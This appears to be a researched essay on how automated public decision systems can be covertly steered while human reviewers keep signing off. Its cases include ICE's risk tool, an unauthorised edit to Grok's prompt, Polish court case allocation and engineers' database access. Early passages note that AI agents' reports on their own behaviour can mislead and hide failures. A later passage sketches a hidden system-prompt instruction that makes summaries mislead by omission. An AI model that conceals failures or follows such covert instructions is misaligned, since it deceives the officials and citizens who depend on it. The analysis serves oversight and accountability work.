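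AI agents make the reviewer's job harder because they carry out many steps and may ask for permission along the way. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. An agent's plans, tool choices and written reasoning can also appear faster than anyone can review them. Experienced software developers cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. But an agent's reports on its own behaviour can be misleading and can conceal failures.

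Mitchell and colleagues connect this to what the researcher Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a system does, the less practice the operator gets, and the less prepared she is when she has to step in. They also warn of a feedback loop in which developers use people's responses to train later systems, so that careless oversight reinforces itself. Their position paper draws on earlier studies, many of them about coding tools. It gives good reason to expect the same trouble from a government procurement agent but does not measure it.

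### When people do catch errors

Other evidence suggests that human reviewers can catch a tool's errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool predicts how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years, and child-welfare staff use the score to help decide which cases to investigate. Green cites *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* as finding that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. This may be because they had information about the family besides the score, which an official who sees only "refuse" on her screen lacks.

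Agencies can change some of the conditions that make officials defer. Perhaps the simplest measure is to ask for a preliminary decision before officials see the system's suggestion, which Green reports can improve the results. At the invented agency, the official would see the household's two incomes, enter "pay", and then see the suggestion to "refuse". The disagreement would give her a reason to look again, and the agency would have a record of it even if she gave in. This takes time, however, and it would not help if someone had altered the income figure before she saw it.

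A better screen could save some of that time. If it showed the legal limit beside both incomes, the official would be able to check the refusal in seconds. Spatola cites an analysis by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, and work best when using them is easier than doing the task unaided and people have an incentive to scrutinise the output.

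Accountability also seems to reduce automation bias. According to *Computer Says No* (2021), it does so because people who feel accountable for their decisions examine them more thoroughly and take in more information. This is in tension with Green's complaint that agencies shift blame onto frontline staff. An agency could perhaps reconcile the two by holding officials responsible for how they checked a claim, but not for system faults they had no way to see.

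Officials also need to learn when they were wrong. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals complained that they got no feedback on their own performance or the AI's, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. The invented agency could provide feedback by having someone else decide a random sample of claims again from the original documents. The sample should include claims on which the official and the system agreed, because these include every wrong refusal that an official missed, and a log of overrides would leave them out.

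Spatola wants agencies to test whether staff can still detect failures after long exposure to a system. A supervisor might add 20 refusals she knows are wrong to a month's work, with a safeguard to stop any letters going out. If the officials catch 12, the agency has a rough idea of what they miss. Mitchell and colleagues suggest deliberate pauses at important points, rotating reviewers, and training people to recognise their own fatigue. Green thinks training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it, and he considers it an open question how much oversight could improve.

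### Mistakes that somebody intended

These studies mostly test whether people notice errors or resist biased advice. None directly tests whether a reviewer notices that somebody is secretly steering a system. The Joint Research Centre's experiment comes close because its generic models pushed choices in a particular direction, but the researchers told participants about the bias. Any conclusion from these studies about hidden control is therefore an inference.

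Deliberate steering is probably harder to notice than an ordinary mistake. A misplaced decimal point might give a household an income of 14, which anyone would question. A hidden operator can leave obvious cases alone and change only borderline ones, where the official would expect some refusals. An operator who can see the override log can also learn which kinds of refusals officials question and avoid them. If the operator is steering payments to ineligible friends, appeals won't expose it, because the friends have no reason to appeal.

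Systems that write text offer more room for this. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing, Relins and Birks (2026) point out that a text can mislead by omitting relevant evidence or overemphasising some of it, even if no single element is wrong. They are discussing the technology's limits, but a person could produce the same effect on purpose. Suppose the invented agency used a language model to summarise claims, and someone added an instruction to begin with any discrepancy and leave out the legal limit. An official who checked each sentence of the summary against the file would find no false statements.

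Whether the decision has a right answer also matters. The household either is or isn't under 1,500, but there may be no correct answer to which of two families should get the only vacant flat. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* explains that when the right outcome is unsettled, it is much harder to determine whether automation bias unduly influenced an overseer. For now, expert testimony appears to be the only workable way to prove such bias. If someone steers discretionary decisions, an official or a court is therefore less likely to recognise any particular result as wrong.

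Still, an official can stop a steered decision without realising that someone steered it. If she sees that 1,470 is below the 1,500 cut-off and overrides the household's refusal, she has defeated the hidden operator in that case, even if she thinks she has corrected a glitch. If she records her reason and someone at the agency reads the overrides together, 40 similar corrections from one district would give the agency grounds to ask who changed the cut-off.

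## Changing a system's rules while officials keep signing

Someone who moves the cut-off can change the results of hundreds of claims, while an official who overrides a refusal corrects only one. Suppose that 300 of the invented agency's 10,000 monthly claims come from households that qualify for the payment and score between 40 and 69. The system recommends paying all of them when the cut-off is 70, but if someone lowers it to 40, the system recommends refusing them all every month until someone changes it back. The officials still open each file, read the recommendation and click. Even if they override a third of these refusals, 200 qualifying households a month lose their payment.

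### Weights, cut-offs and permitted outputs

Someone could get the same result by changing a weight, which is how much a fact counts towards the score. If the gap between the two income figures counted for more, the household's score might rise from 45 to 75, above the unchanged cut-off of 70. Someone could also change the permitted outputs, which are the recommendations the system can give. If "pay" were removed, every claim would reach the officials marked "refuse" or "refer to a senior official", however low it scored.

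These changes leave different traces in the household's file. If the weight was changed, the file shows a score of 75, and the household looks suspicious to an auditor. If the cut-off was changed, the file still shows 45, so an auditor who knows that the cut-off should be 70 can spot the problem. If "pay" was removed from the list, the file shows a claim that the system scored as harmless and the agency refused anyway. Records of each version of the settings would expose all three changes. Without them, the removal of "pay" is probably the easiest to detect, because the agency's own scores contradict its decisions. Lawyers in New York found such a contradiction in the data on immigration detention.

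### ICE's risk tool

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), arrests and detains people it wants to deport. The law lets it release many of them while the immigration courts consider their cases. Within 48 hours of the arrest, an ICE officer has to decide whether the person would be a danger to others or likely to miss hearings.

Since 2013, officers across the country have used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment to help with this decision. According to BuzzFeed News' *The Trump Administration Now Jails Nearly Every Immigrant It Arrests*, officers enter the answers to up to 178 questions about matters such as the person's biography and ties to the community. The tool rates the person's danger to the public and risk of flight, then makes a recommendation. It originally had four to choose from:

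- detain the person
- release the person on bond, a sum of money that guarantees their return
- release the person without bond
- refer the decision to a supervisor

The officer and a supervisor each record whether they agree, and ICE then issues its decision. In Baum and Laux's terms, they are in the loop because the tool can't detain or release anyone without them.

Kate Evans and Robert Koulish, who study immigration detention, went to court to obtain the tool's scoring rules. According to their paper *Manipulating Risk* (2020), ICE changed the points for certain criminal offences and the thresholds between risk levels, so that characteristics once rated as low danger were now rated as moderate. They say these changes were meant to make supervisors override the tool less often. ICE had told supervisors from the start that they could override it to follow their office's existing detention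 policy. ICE was therefore adjusting the tool to match its officials' decisions, whereas officials elsewhere often defer to the machine.

ICE also took away two of the tool's four recommendations. Lawyers for Jose Velesaca, a man in ICE detention, allege in a federal court complaint that ICE removed the tool's option to recommend bond in 2015 and release without bond in mid-2017 (*ACLU Complaint Against ICE for Running Rigged Detainee Release Algorithm*, The Intercept, 2020). After that, the tool could only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor.

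DHS has confirmed the second change. ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* quotes the department as saying it removed "release" to bring the tool into line with President Trump's executive order against "catch and release". It is less clear whether and when the tool lost the bond option. ICE spokesman Matthew Bourke said in 2018 that the tool could still make recommendations on bond. But David Hausman, a political scientist who analysed ICE's data for Velesaca's lawyers, concluded that it had apparently stopped being able to do so around 2015. In 2022, ICE also agreed to tell its New York officers that the tool, as then programmed, might not recommend bond or release alone. This supports the lawyers' account of what the tool could do, but not their date for the change.

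The people in detention could hardly have discovered this from their own files. Amy Belsher, a lawyer at the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), told The Intercept that ICE gives them a basic form stating only that it has decided to detain them, without the tool's ratings or recommendation. Reuters made the removal of "release" public in 2018, and ICE confirmed it. The NYCLU asked for ICE's records that July and sued in December after months of almost no response. It used the data it obtained as the basis for Velesaca's case, which it brought with the Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organisation, in February 2020.

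### What the New York figures show

According to the complaint, ICE's New York office released about 47% of the people the tool rated low risk between 2013 and June 2017, but only 3% between June 2017 and September 2019. After the 2017 change, the office allegedly departed from the tool's detention recommendations in less than 1% of cases.

In *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2020), Alvin Hellerstein, the judge in the case, reproduces Hausman's underlying counts for people rated low for both danger and flight risk.

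| Final decision | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Release without bond | 348 (40%) | 9 (3%) |
| Bond set | 61 (7%) | 3 (1%) |
| Detention without bond | 465 (53%) | 310 (96%) |
| All low-risk cases | 874 | 322 |

The 47% in the complaint includes people who were offered bond, while the 3% seems to leave them out. If both kinds of release are counted in both periods, the rate falls from 47% to just under 4%, which is almost the same drop. The Intercept's article about the case makes a more serious error by presenting the rise in detention from 53% to 97% as a rise in how often the algorithm recommended detention. In Hausman's analysis, these percentages refer to ICE's final decisions, including those that supervisors made without any recommendation from the tool.

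The meaning of "low risk" also changed over time. If Evans and Koulish are right about the thresholds, some people who would have been rated low risk in 2013 no longer were a few years later. Those who still got that rating were presumably safer on average, which should have made ICE more willing to release them.

The fall also seems to have begun before June 2017. According to the complaint, the office released or offered bond to about 40% of all arrested people in 2013 and 2014. Hausman's counts average 29% for the whole period up to June 2017, so the rate after 2014 must have been below 29%. This fits the alleged loss of the bond option in 2015, but other changes at the office could have had the same effect.

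People who stayed in detention waited between several weeks and nearly three months to see an immigration judge. Velesaca's lawyers say that about 40% of them then got bond. Immigration judges see more evidence than an ICE officer does in the first 48 hours, so their decisions should differ somewhat from ICE's, but it's hard to see how the extra evidence could explain a gap this large.

### ICE's reply and the judge's findings

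Bourke had already given ICE's main defence in 2018, that "final custody decisions are always made by ICE deportation officers". In court, William Joyce, a deputy director of the New York office, denied that the office had a policy of refusing release. He said officers considered each person's circumstances, and most of the people they arrested had come to ICE's attention through the criminal justice system. In the 2019 fiscal year, 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests involved someone with a conviction or pending charges. Joyce also said that more people nationwide were missing their hearings after ICE released them.

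Hellerstein didn't find this persuasive. Joyce's facts could explain a sudden fall in releases only if they had also changed suddenly around 2017, and ICE didn't claim they had. Other evidence showed that the office was arresting more people with no criminal background than before. ICE's lawyers also pointed out that the tool was referring more decisions to supervisors and that officials were departing from its recommendations more often. The judge answered that neither point explained why so many more people were being refused release.

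He concluded that Velesaca's side was likely to prove that the no-release policy existed, and that ICE could not credibly dispute what its own data strongly showed. He made this preliminary finding to decide whether the detainees needed protection while the case continued, and the case never reached a trial. He commented only briefly on the software, noting that it seemed to recommend release less often after the changes. His order barred the New York office from applying stricter release practices than it had used before 6 June 2017, but didn't require ICE to restore the missing options.

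### Did the software cause the fall?

ICE's defence that officers made every final decision may well be true. If it is, the officers and their supervisors are responsible for much of the fall.

The best evidence comes from 2018, the first full year after the change. That year the New York office handled 128 people in the lowest risk group. According to data that the NYCLU gave to BuzzFeed News, the tool referred 119 of them to a supervisor and recommended detention for the other nine. Supervisors then chose to detain nearly all of the 119, although the tool hadn't recommended it. The complaint's figure of less than 1% covers only cases where the tool recommended detention, so it could apply to at most nine of these 128 people.

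Before 2017, officers also released people even though the tool rarely recommended it. A 2015 DHS report cited by the ABA Journal found that by December 2013 the tool recommended release only 0.6% of the time. That figure isn't specific to New York, and it may leave out recommendations of bond. But the New York office released or offered bond to roughly 40% of arrested people around that time, so removing the "release" option can't by itself have blocked most such releases.

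Before the change, an officer who agreed with a recommendation to release someone could simply accept it. Afterward, somebody had to propose release without the tool's support, and the NYCLU says that an officer has to manually override a recommendation to detain. The change also affected what counted as disagreement. If the tool recommended release and a supervisor detained the person, the file would show an override. If the tool referred the case to the supervisor without a recommendation, he could detain the same person without overriding anything. An auditor who looked only at overrides might then think that officials had begun to agree with the tool.

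A comparison with other ICE offices would help to separate the effect of the software from that of the New York office's release policy. All the offices used the altered tool, but the lawyers alleged a blanket policy only in New York. If low-risk people elsewhere kept getting released after June 2017, the software can't have been the main cause. The data in the complaint covers only the New York region, so it doesn't allow this comparison. The software may have contributed, but the office's release policy was probably the main cause.

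ICE also doesn't fit the definition of a hidden operator very well. It changed its own tool, it gave a reason when journalists asked, and nobody has alleged that an outsider steered the results. But for about a year, the people in detention had no way of knowing that ICE had removed "release" from the list. Someone with access to the tool's settings but no authority over ICE's policy could have removed the option just as easily.

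### The settlement and what followed

ICE appealed Hellerstein's order in July 2020 and withdrew the appeal that October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*. The two sides negotiated through much of 2021 and settled in March 2022. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (2022), ICE admitted no wrongdoing and did not concede that it had ever had a no-release policy. It promised that its New York office would decide each case individually, record the main reasons on a worksheet, and not adopt a blanket policy of refusing release.

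The settlement left the tool with only its two remaining recommendations, but ICE agreed to remind officers that release and bond were always available and that the tool was "not the final decisionmaker". For three years, ICE also had to send the detainees' lawyers regular data on each case, including the tool's risk scores, its recommendation, whether the officer and supervisor agreed, and the final decision. With that data, the lawyers could repeat Hausman's comparison without suing for records again.

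ICE could still change the tool. It had to tell the lawyers if a change removed a data field it was reporting, but it could change the weights or thresholds without removing any fields. The lawyers would have had to infer such a change from the scores.

The reminder to officers seems to have achieved very little. In 2025 Hellerstein ruled that ICE was violating the settlement. Newsday reports that between March 2022 and February 2025 the New York office released 0.8% of people and set bond for another 0.4%, and that the judge found no measurable change in its practices. This ruling is firmer than his preliminary finding of 2020 because it decided whether ICE had complied. The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* reports that he ordered ICE to work out a compliance plan with the detainees' lawyers and extended the monitoring by a day for every day that ICE fails to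 comply. Officers had written instructions that they could release people and still almost never did. This is further evidence that the policy mattered more than the software, though it isn't a clean test because nobody restored the missing recommendations.

In July 2025 ICE restricted release again, this time with a memo telling agents to deny bond to anyone who had entered the country without inspection. Law&Crime's *Judge tears into ICE for 'pretextual' abuse of power and 'villainy'* reports that hundreds of district judges have since rejected the government's approach. A judge can read a memo and decide whether it is lawful, but in the Velesaca case the lawyers first had to infer a policy from thousands of individual decisions while ICE denied it existed.

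### Editing a language model's instructions

An agency that uses a language model, software that generates text, can alter the model's behaviour without changing any weights or thresholds. Whoever runs the model usually gives it a system prompt, standing instructions sent with every request. Suppose the invented agency had a language model recommend whether to pay each claim. Someone with access to the system prompt could add the sentence "Treat any difference between the income figures as a sign of fraud", and it would apply to all 10,000 claims the following month.

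Such an edit takes no programming skill, and it can be selective. The sentence could cover only one district, or only claims that an official would find hard to judge. The model could also write a different, plausible reason for each refusal, whereas a lowered cut-off would produce the same "income mismatch" every time. But language models don't follow instructions as predictably as a program applies a cut-off, so a secret instruction may show up where its author didn't want it.

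Something similar happened in May 2025 to Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, although Grok was answering users of the social network X, not making government decisions. Users noticed that it kept bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when they had asked about something else. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt early on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change broke its internal policies and bypassed its normal review process, but did not name the person responsible.

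xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and to set up a team to monitor the bot's answers around the clock. The account of what happened inside the company comes from xAI itself, so it shows what the company says it found rather than what an outside investigator established.

People noticed the edit within a day because it made Grok's answers so strange. A narrower instruction might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Publishing the prompt would make such an edit harder to hide, provided that the system uses the published text. Someone reading the prompt on GitHub can't check whether it does.

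## Interference in how cases are assigned by computer

When a court uses a computer to assign cases to judges at random, publishing the rules has the same problem as publishing Grok's prompt, because readers can't tell whether the computer follows them. Courts also have a difficulty that the invented benefits agency doesn't, because if ten judges are equally likely to get a case, no single assignment can look wrong.

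Courts draw lots so that nobody can choose who hears a case. Judges differ in how they read the law and use their discretion, so someone who can pick the judge may never need to pressure her. Someone who picks the judge is in the same position as the department chair who gave her decision to a committee she knew agreed with her. EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz*, a commentary on a recent Polish dispute, calls random allocation the supposed cure for this. Software can run the draw quickly, take each judge's workload into account and produce a report afterwards.

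### Ways around a fair draw

Suppose a court has ten judges and a generator that gives each an equal chance at every new case. Someone wants a particular case to go to a judge he prefers but can't tamper with the generator. In an ordinary draw, that judge has a 10% chance of getting the case.

Someone who wants a case to go to a particular judge could start by shrinking the pool of judges. If all ten are available for the draw, her chance of getting the case is 10%. It rises to 20% if five of the others are on leave, and to 50% if eight are. A registrar, the court employee who runs the draws, could achieve this by holding the file until August, when many judges are on leave. Moving an unwanted judge to another division has a more lasting effect, because it removes that judge from every later draw as well.

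The legal protection of judges against transfers therefore has some bearing on lotteries. Strasbourg Observers, a blog about the European Court of Human Rights, discusses *Biliński v. Poland*, in which the court ruled against Poland over the transfer of a Warsaw district judge. The court recognised that judges' protection against arbitrary transfers also covers moves between divisions of the same court. The case concerned the judge's own rights, but a rule that stops officials from moving judges at will also makes it harder to rearrange the pool of judges.

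How a clerk classifies a case also affects which judge gets it. If only two of the ten judges handle insolvencies and the preferred judge is one of them, filing a contract dispute as an insolvency raises her chance of getting the case from 10% to 50%. Many cases could reasonably go under more than one heading, so a false label can pass for an ordinary judgement call. Some courts might send related cases to the judge who has the first one, so marking a case as "related" would bypass the draw. If the software gives more cases to judges with lighter workloads, whoever enters the workloads can also affect the odds.

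Finally, a court may assign some cases by hand, for example because they are urgent or the system is down. Even if it draws lots for 95% of its cases, the other 5% could include every case a minister cares about. Researchers can use statistical tests to look for odd patterns in these manual assignments, as a Swiss study did.

None of this requires changing the software. The generator would pass a technical inspection, and the report of the draw would be accurate about everything that happened after somebody chose the pool and the category.

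### Three draws instead of one

The registrar might also be able to cancel a draw and run it again. The preferred judge has a 90% chance of not coming up in any one draw, so the chance that she doesn't come up in three draws is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%. If the registrar can draw up to three times and stops when the preferred judge comes up, that judge gets the case about 27% of the time. Keeping a case away from one particular judge is much easier, because the registrar only has to draw again if that judge comes up.

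| Draws allowed | Chance of getting the preferred judge | Chance of ending up with the unwanted judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 7 | 52% | almost zero |
| 22 | 90% | almost zero |

The registrar can only accept or reject the computer's choice of judge, a power that Chiodo and colleagues call trivial monitoring. But if each rejection leads to a new random result, she can keep rejecting results until she gets the judge she wants. An official who can block a benefits refusal once does not have this power.

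Courts can't forbid all repeated draws, because some are legitimate. The first judge may turn out to be married to one of the lawyers, or the connection may fail halfway through. But courts can record every draw, including the cancelled ones.

Interference is hard to detect from the final assignments alone. Suppose the court gets 1,000 cases a year, and in 20 of them the registrar runs the draw up to three times to help the preferred judge. On average, that judge gets about five of the 20 cases instead of two. Her total for the year rises from about 100 to about 103, but chance alone often moves that total up or down by ten. A log of every draw would contain, on average, 34 discarded results for those 20 cases.

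Avoiding a judge is harder to detect. With one repeat allowed, the registrar would discard only about two draws in the same 20 cases, which would hardly worry an auditor who saw only the number of cancelled draws. If the log also gave the name of the judge drawn each time, the auditor would see that both cancelled draws had produced the same judge. If it gave the reasons for cancelling, the auditor could check whether they were true.

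The log has to include draws that somebody ran but abandoned before creating an official report. Otherwise the registrar can run several draws in private and save the one she likes, and the saved report will look exactly like an honest first draw. Verifiable random draws, which outsiders can check, are one way to deal with this.

### Poland's system and what outsiders can see

Polish courts assign cases using a program called SLPS (*System Losowego Przydziału Spraw*, or "system for the random allocation of cases"). The justice minister's department developed it, and the minister sets the rules for the draw by regulation. A member of the government therefore controls both the program and its rules, even though courts often rule on what the government does.

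The ministry has not published the program's source code. A Warsaw court complained about this in questions it sent to the EU's Court of Justice, which appear in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sąd Okręgowy w Warszawie* (2025). The Warsaw court said the only public information was on an official website, the Public Information Bulletin, and that nobody could use it to check how the algorithm worked or how vulnerable it was to errors and manipulation. The Court of Justice had not tested these claims.

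People outside the courts have also made information requests about the system. They could learn how the draw should work from a description of the algorithm, and could check the source code for mistakes or hidden exceptions. But they would need a record of the draws to find out whether a registrar repeated a particular one.

The minister can also change the rules openly, by published regulation, which lets opponents see what to challenge. In November 2025 the Constitutional Tribunal considered a challenge by the National Council of the Judiciary and others to a new ministerial regulation. The heading of Trybunał Konstytucyjny's *The Minister of Justice’s Regulation amending the Regulation on the Rules* (2025) describes the regulation as a departure from the draw required by statute. The Tribunal was poorly suited to settle the dispute because the Court of Justice has ruled that it no longer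 qualifies as an independent and impartial tribunal established by law, as Jaraczewski and Pech (2026) explain in *Kangaroo Courts and EU Law*.

### The judge who gave up 100 cases

The Warsaw court's questions arose from two appeals about late payments in commercial disputes. TVN24, a Polish broadcaster, reports that in 2024 SLPS assigned both to the same judge of the Warsaw Regional Court. She later moved to another division. The court's college, an administrative body, then granted her request to be released from 100 of her cases, without giving reasons.

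The 100 cases went back into SLPS, which drew new judges for them, and most went to a single judge. She complained that the work was unevenly distributed, but her complaint failed. She then began to doubt whether a court counts as independent and lawfully established if its judge got the case this way. Her doubts led to the questions to the Court of Justice, under the fictitious case name *Rowicz*.

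One judge getting most of the 100 cases looks odd, but it doesn't show that anyone interfered. If ten judges had each had an equal chance, the probability of one of them getting more than half would be far below one in a billion. But SLPS may not have been choosing among that many judges, or giving each an equal chance. With only two judges available, one of them would usually get more than half. The software might also have been designed to give more cases to a judge who had few. The result still needs an explanation, which the list of available judges and their workloads at each draw could probably provide.

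Releasing a judge from a case after she has been assigned it deserves at least as much attention as the software. It has the same effect as cancelling the first draw, but can happen months later. Officials have little room to steer cases if they release a judge from all of hers because she has changed divisions, but if they can choose which cases to take from her, they have much the same power as the registrar. EU Law Radar argues that a random draw after an irregular removal "launders the irregularity", because the result looks random even though somebody intervened one step earlier.

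Neither the judge's request nor the redrawing of her cases proves that anyone did this in Warsaw. In its questions, the Warsaw court called the release arbitrary and said it did not meet the legal criteria, but did not claim that anyone wanted the two payment disputes to reach a particular judge.

The Court of Justice of the EU had already ruled on a harsher removal, in which the college of the regional court in Słupsk took about 70 pending cases away from a judge without her consent in October 2021. According to its press release *Indépendance des juges* (2025), the Court held that such a decision must rest on objective and precise criteria, and that the college must give reasons so that people can rule out an arbitrary removal or a disguised disciplinary punishment. *Rowicz* raised the question of whether the judge's consent makes a difference.

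The case also drew attention as a dispute about AI. CADE's *Court of Justice of the EU faces landmark question* describes SLPS as powered by AI, but the Warsaw court calls it a random number generator. The court still cited a recital of the EU's AI Act that classifies some AI used by courts as high-risk, partly because of its opacity. EU Law Radar points out that the Act did not yet apply to these events and that a random number generator is not obviously an AI system. The possible ways of interfering with SLPS are the same whether or not it counts as AI.

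### The Advocate General's Opinion

An Advocate General of the Court of Justice proposes an answer before the judges decide, but the proposal doesn't bind them. Advocate General Dean Spielmann gave his Opinion in *Rowicz* on 19 March 2026. He objected to the release but largely accepted the lottery.

In his view, EU law rules out national legislation that lets a court's college take cases away from a judge if the legislation sets no criteria and doesn't require reasons. According to TVN24's summary of his reasoning, the judge's consent makes no difference, because superiors could have pressured her to give it. This seems right as a safeguard against hidden influence. Otherwise, a file recording that the cases were moved "at the judge's own request" would end the inquiry without identifying the person who pressed her to make it.

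Spielmann accepted random allocation without human intervention as long as safeguards prevent arbitrary use and undue interference. He thought the minister's role in creating the system and setting its rules appeared organisational and raised no concern about influence over assignments. He considered it enough that the court hearing the case could review the assignment, at a party's request or on its own initiative, and did not think the Warsaw judge needed a right to challenge it herself.

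The most contentious part of the Opinion concerns the source code. Spielmann thought the published algorithm and the reports of the draws guaranteed enough transparency, and saw no sign of irregularity in the ministry's decision to withhold the code. EU Law Radar, which discusses only his proposed answers, notes that they don't address the code directly but leave it to be considered in deciding whether there are enough safeguards. It had argued that keeping the code secret turns a fair draw into "an article of faith", because the parties can't rebut the assumption that the system worked. The sub-postmasters accused on the basis of Horizon's figures were in a similar position, though they faced criminal convictions rather than an unexpected judge in a payment dispute.

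Access to the code would help to find a built-in preference for certain judges, which a published description of the algorithm could omit. But someone can repeat draws or reclassify cases without altering the code, and good reports would do more to expose that. If the reports list every draw, the judges in the pool and any cancelled result, a party can check a good deal without the code. Spielmann's guarantee misses repeated draws, the simplest kind of interference, if the reports show only the final one.

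### The judgment of 15 October 2026

The Court of Justice ruled on 15 October 2026. *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026), an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, reports that the Court held that the court to which SLPS reassigned the cases is an independent and impartial tribunal previously established by law, even though the judge who received them could not challenge the reassignment. According to the article, the Court also said that SLPS should operate on transparent rules that prevent arbitrary use and interference by unauthorised people.

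The holding, as Rzeczpospolita reports it, matches Spielmann's Opinion on the missing right to a challenge but may differ on the release. It refers to the first judge's request to give up the cases, which Spielmann considered irrelevant. If her request was important to the outcome, a court that received cases taken from an unwilling colleague, as in Słupsk, might be in a different position. The two views could also be compatible, since Polish law on releasing judges could lack proper criteria without making this particular court unlawful.

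In a commentary written before the judgment, EU Law Radar had hoped the Court would go further and build on *W.Ż.*, a 2021 case about an irregularly appointed judge. In that case, reasonable doubt about the judge's independence was enough, without proof of actual bias, and a national court has to treat an order by such a judge as void. If the Court had also required case assignments to be verifiable, software like SLPS would have become open to audit throughout the EU. The reported requirement for transparent rules is weaker, because people can know the rules of a draw without being able to verify that a court followed them.

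The word "unauthorised" could also be hard to apply. It clearly covers a hacker who changes a result, but a registrar who repeats a draw may be fully entitled to do so, and a minister has legal authority to write the rules. Much depends on whether courts treat a permitted action done for an improper purpose as interference, and on whether the ban on arbitrary use covers it.

Nobody has proved that anyone manipulated SLPS in this case. The judgment does not rule it out either, because in this type of procedure the Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the facts to the national court. The release and the redraw did take place, and the college gave no reasons for the release. The remaining suspicions about SLPS concern what somebody could do without leaving a trace the parties can see.

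### Yellow notes at the Constitutional Tribunal

The most detailed Polish allegations of steering concern the Constitutional Tribunal, where officials assigned judges by hand. Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, a judge there, presented a binder that she said contained yellow notes with instructions on which judges to assign to which cases. According to Interia's *Korwin-Piotrowska pokazuje żółte karteczki*, she read out an instruction to replace Julia Przyłębska, then the Tribunal's president, with a named judge in one case. Another note listed three judges who were not to receive cases from 27 April 2023. She also said that all compulsory vaccination cases had gone to the same panel.

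She called this manual manipulation of the panels and thought it had affected outcomes. She said more of the notes came from Przyłębska's presidency, from 2016 to 2024, than from that of her successor, Bogdan Święczkowski.

This allegation comes from someone with a stake in the matter. Korwin-Piotrowska had taken charge of the Tribunal on 30 October 2026 and suspended Święczkowski from his duties as president. Święczkowski called this a usurpation, and Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, called it a forcible takeover of a constitutional body. If the notes are genuine, they would be good evidence that somebody gave instructions about the panels, but proving that the instructions changed a ruling would take more evidence. The notes would also be unusually helpful, because an instruction given by telephone would have left no such record.

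OKO.press' *TK zmienia zasady wprowadzone przez PiS* (2026) reports that a general assembly of the Tribunal's judges adopted new rules for assigning judges to cases on 4 December. According to TVN24's *Zgromadzenie sędziów w Trybunale Konstytucyjnym przyjęło uchwałę. Dotyczy przydziału spraw*, eight judges took part in the discussion, all elected by the current parliament. In the resolution, the assembly said that much of the earlier practice did not follow the statutory rules. Under the new rules, the president must assign judges in alphabetical order, taking into account the type and number of cases and the order in which they arrived. The president may depart from alphabetical order only in exceptional cases and must give specific reasons each time.

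An alphabetical list needs no software, and anyone who has the list of judges and the order of the cases can check it. But it is also predictable, so a clerk who knows that the preferred judge is third in line can hold a file back until two other cases have been assigned. She is then certain to get the case, instead of having a 10% chance. A random draw would prevent this, but people outside the court would find it harder to check. The Tribunal's rule therefore depends on an honest record of when each case arrived, much as a lottery depends on an honest record of every draw.

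### Bulgaria's LawChoice and Hungary's Kúria

In Bulgaria, suspicion centred on the software itself, a program called LawChoice that courts used to assign cases. Inspectors found that it was open to unauthorised intervention. This is stronger evidence than anything established about SLPS, which the Warsaw court complained it had no means of checking. But the inspectors had found a weakness, and to show that somebody had used it to steer a case, an investigator would need evidence about a particular draw, such as a changed or discarded result.

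A weakness like this also harms honest courts. If someone could alter an assignment without leaving a trace, a clean log doesn't prove that nobody did. A judge who got a politically sensitive case by chance then can't use the log to rebut an accusation that somebody picked her.

Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria, publishes its case allocation logs, which outsiders can use to count how often each judge gets a case and to look for unexpected gaps. People have also asked the Kúria for the software's specification and code. The logs record what the system did, the specification sets out what it should have done, and the code would help explain any difference between the two.

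Neither a request for documents nor a refusal to hand them over is evidence of manipulation. As with the Polish reports, how much the Kúria's logs can prove depends on whether they include cancelled draws and the judges available for each draw.

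## Control by those who build and maintain the system

The engineers who build and maintain a system have access to nearly all of it, so they don't need a weakness like the one inspectors found in LawChoice. An agency can restrict this access but can't eliminate it, because the engineers need it to repair faults and install updates.

### Access from beneath the screen

At the invented benefits agency, the reviewing official uses a program that shows her a claim and lets her approve or override the result. The program reads claims from a database and stores her answers there. An engineer with privileged access (administrator rights) can open the same database directly. The program's limits on the official don't apply to him, and his changes might not appear on her screen.

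Suppose he raises the household's tax-office figure above the legal limit just before the system processes the claim, then restores the correct figure of 1,470 after the official has approved the refusal. Unless the system kept a copy of what it showed her, an auditor who opens the file next year will see 1,470 and may conclude that she was careless.

He could also change the software. As with Grok's published prompt, someone who reads the source code can't check that the agency's computers run it. A version with an exception for a few claims would look the same to the official.

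Some support tools let an engineer work under a user's account, for example to reproduce a fault she has reported. If he approves a claim that way, the file records her as the approver. Access records can show that he did it, unless he can edit them too.

The people with this access may work for the provider, for a contractor, or for the company that rents out the computers. Some governments give the job to a state technology agency. If the agency serves several ministries, a few of its administrators may be able to reach tax records, welfare claims and public tenders. A ministry that suspects interference might then have to ask the same agency to investigate.

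### The access that the Post Office denied

Bugs in Horizon produced false losses, but Fujitsu's engineers could also change a branch's accounts from their own offices. Sub-postmasters suspected this for years, and the Post Office denied it. In 2015 the Post Office said publicly that neither it nor Fujitsu could edit or remove a transaction once a branch had recorded it.

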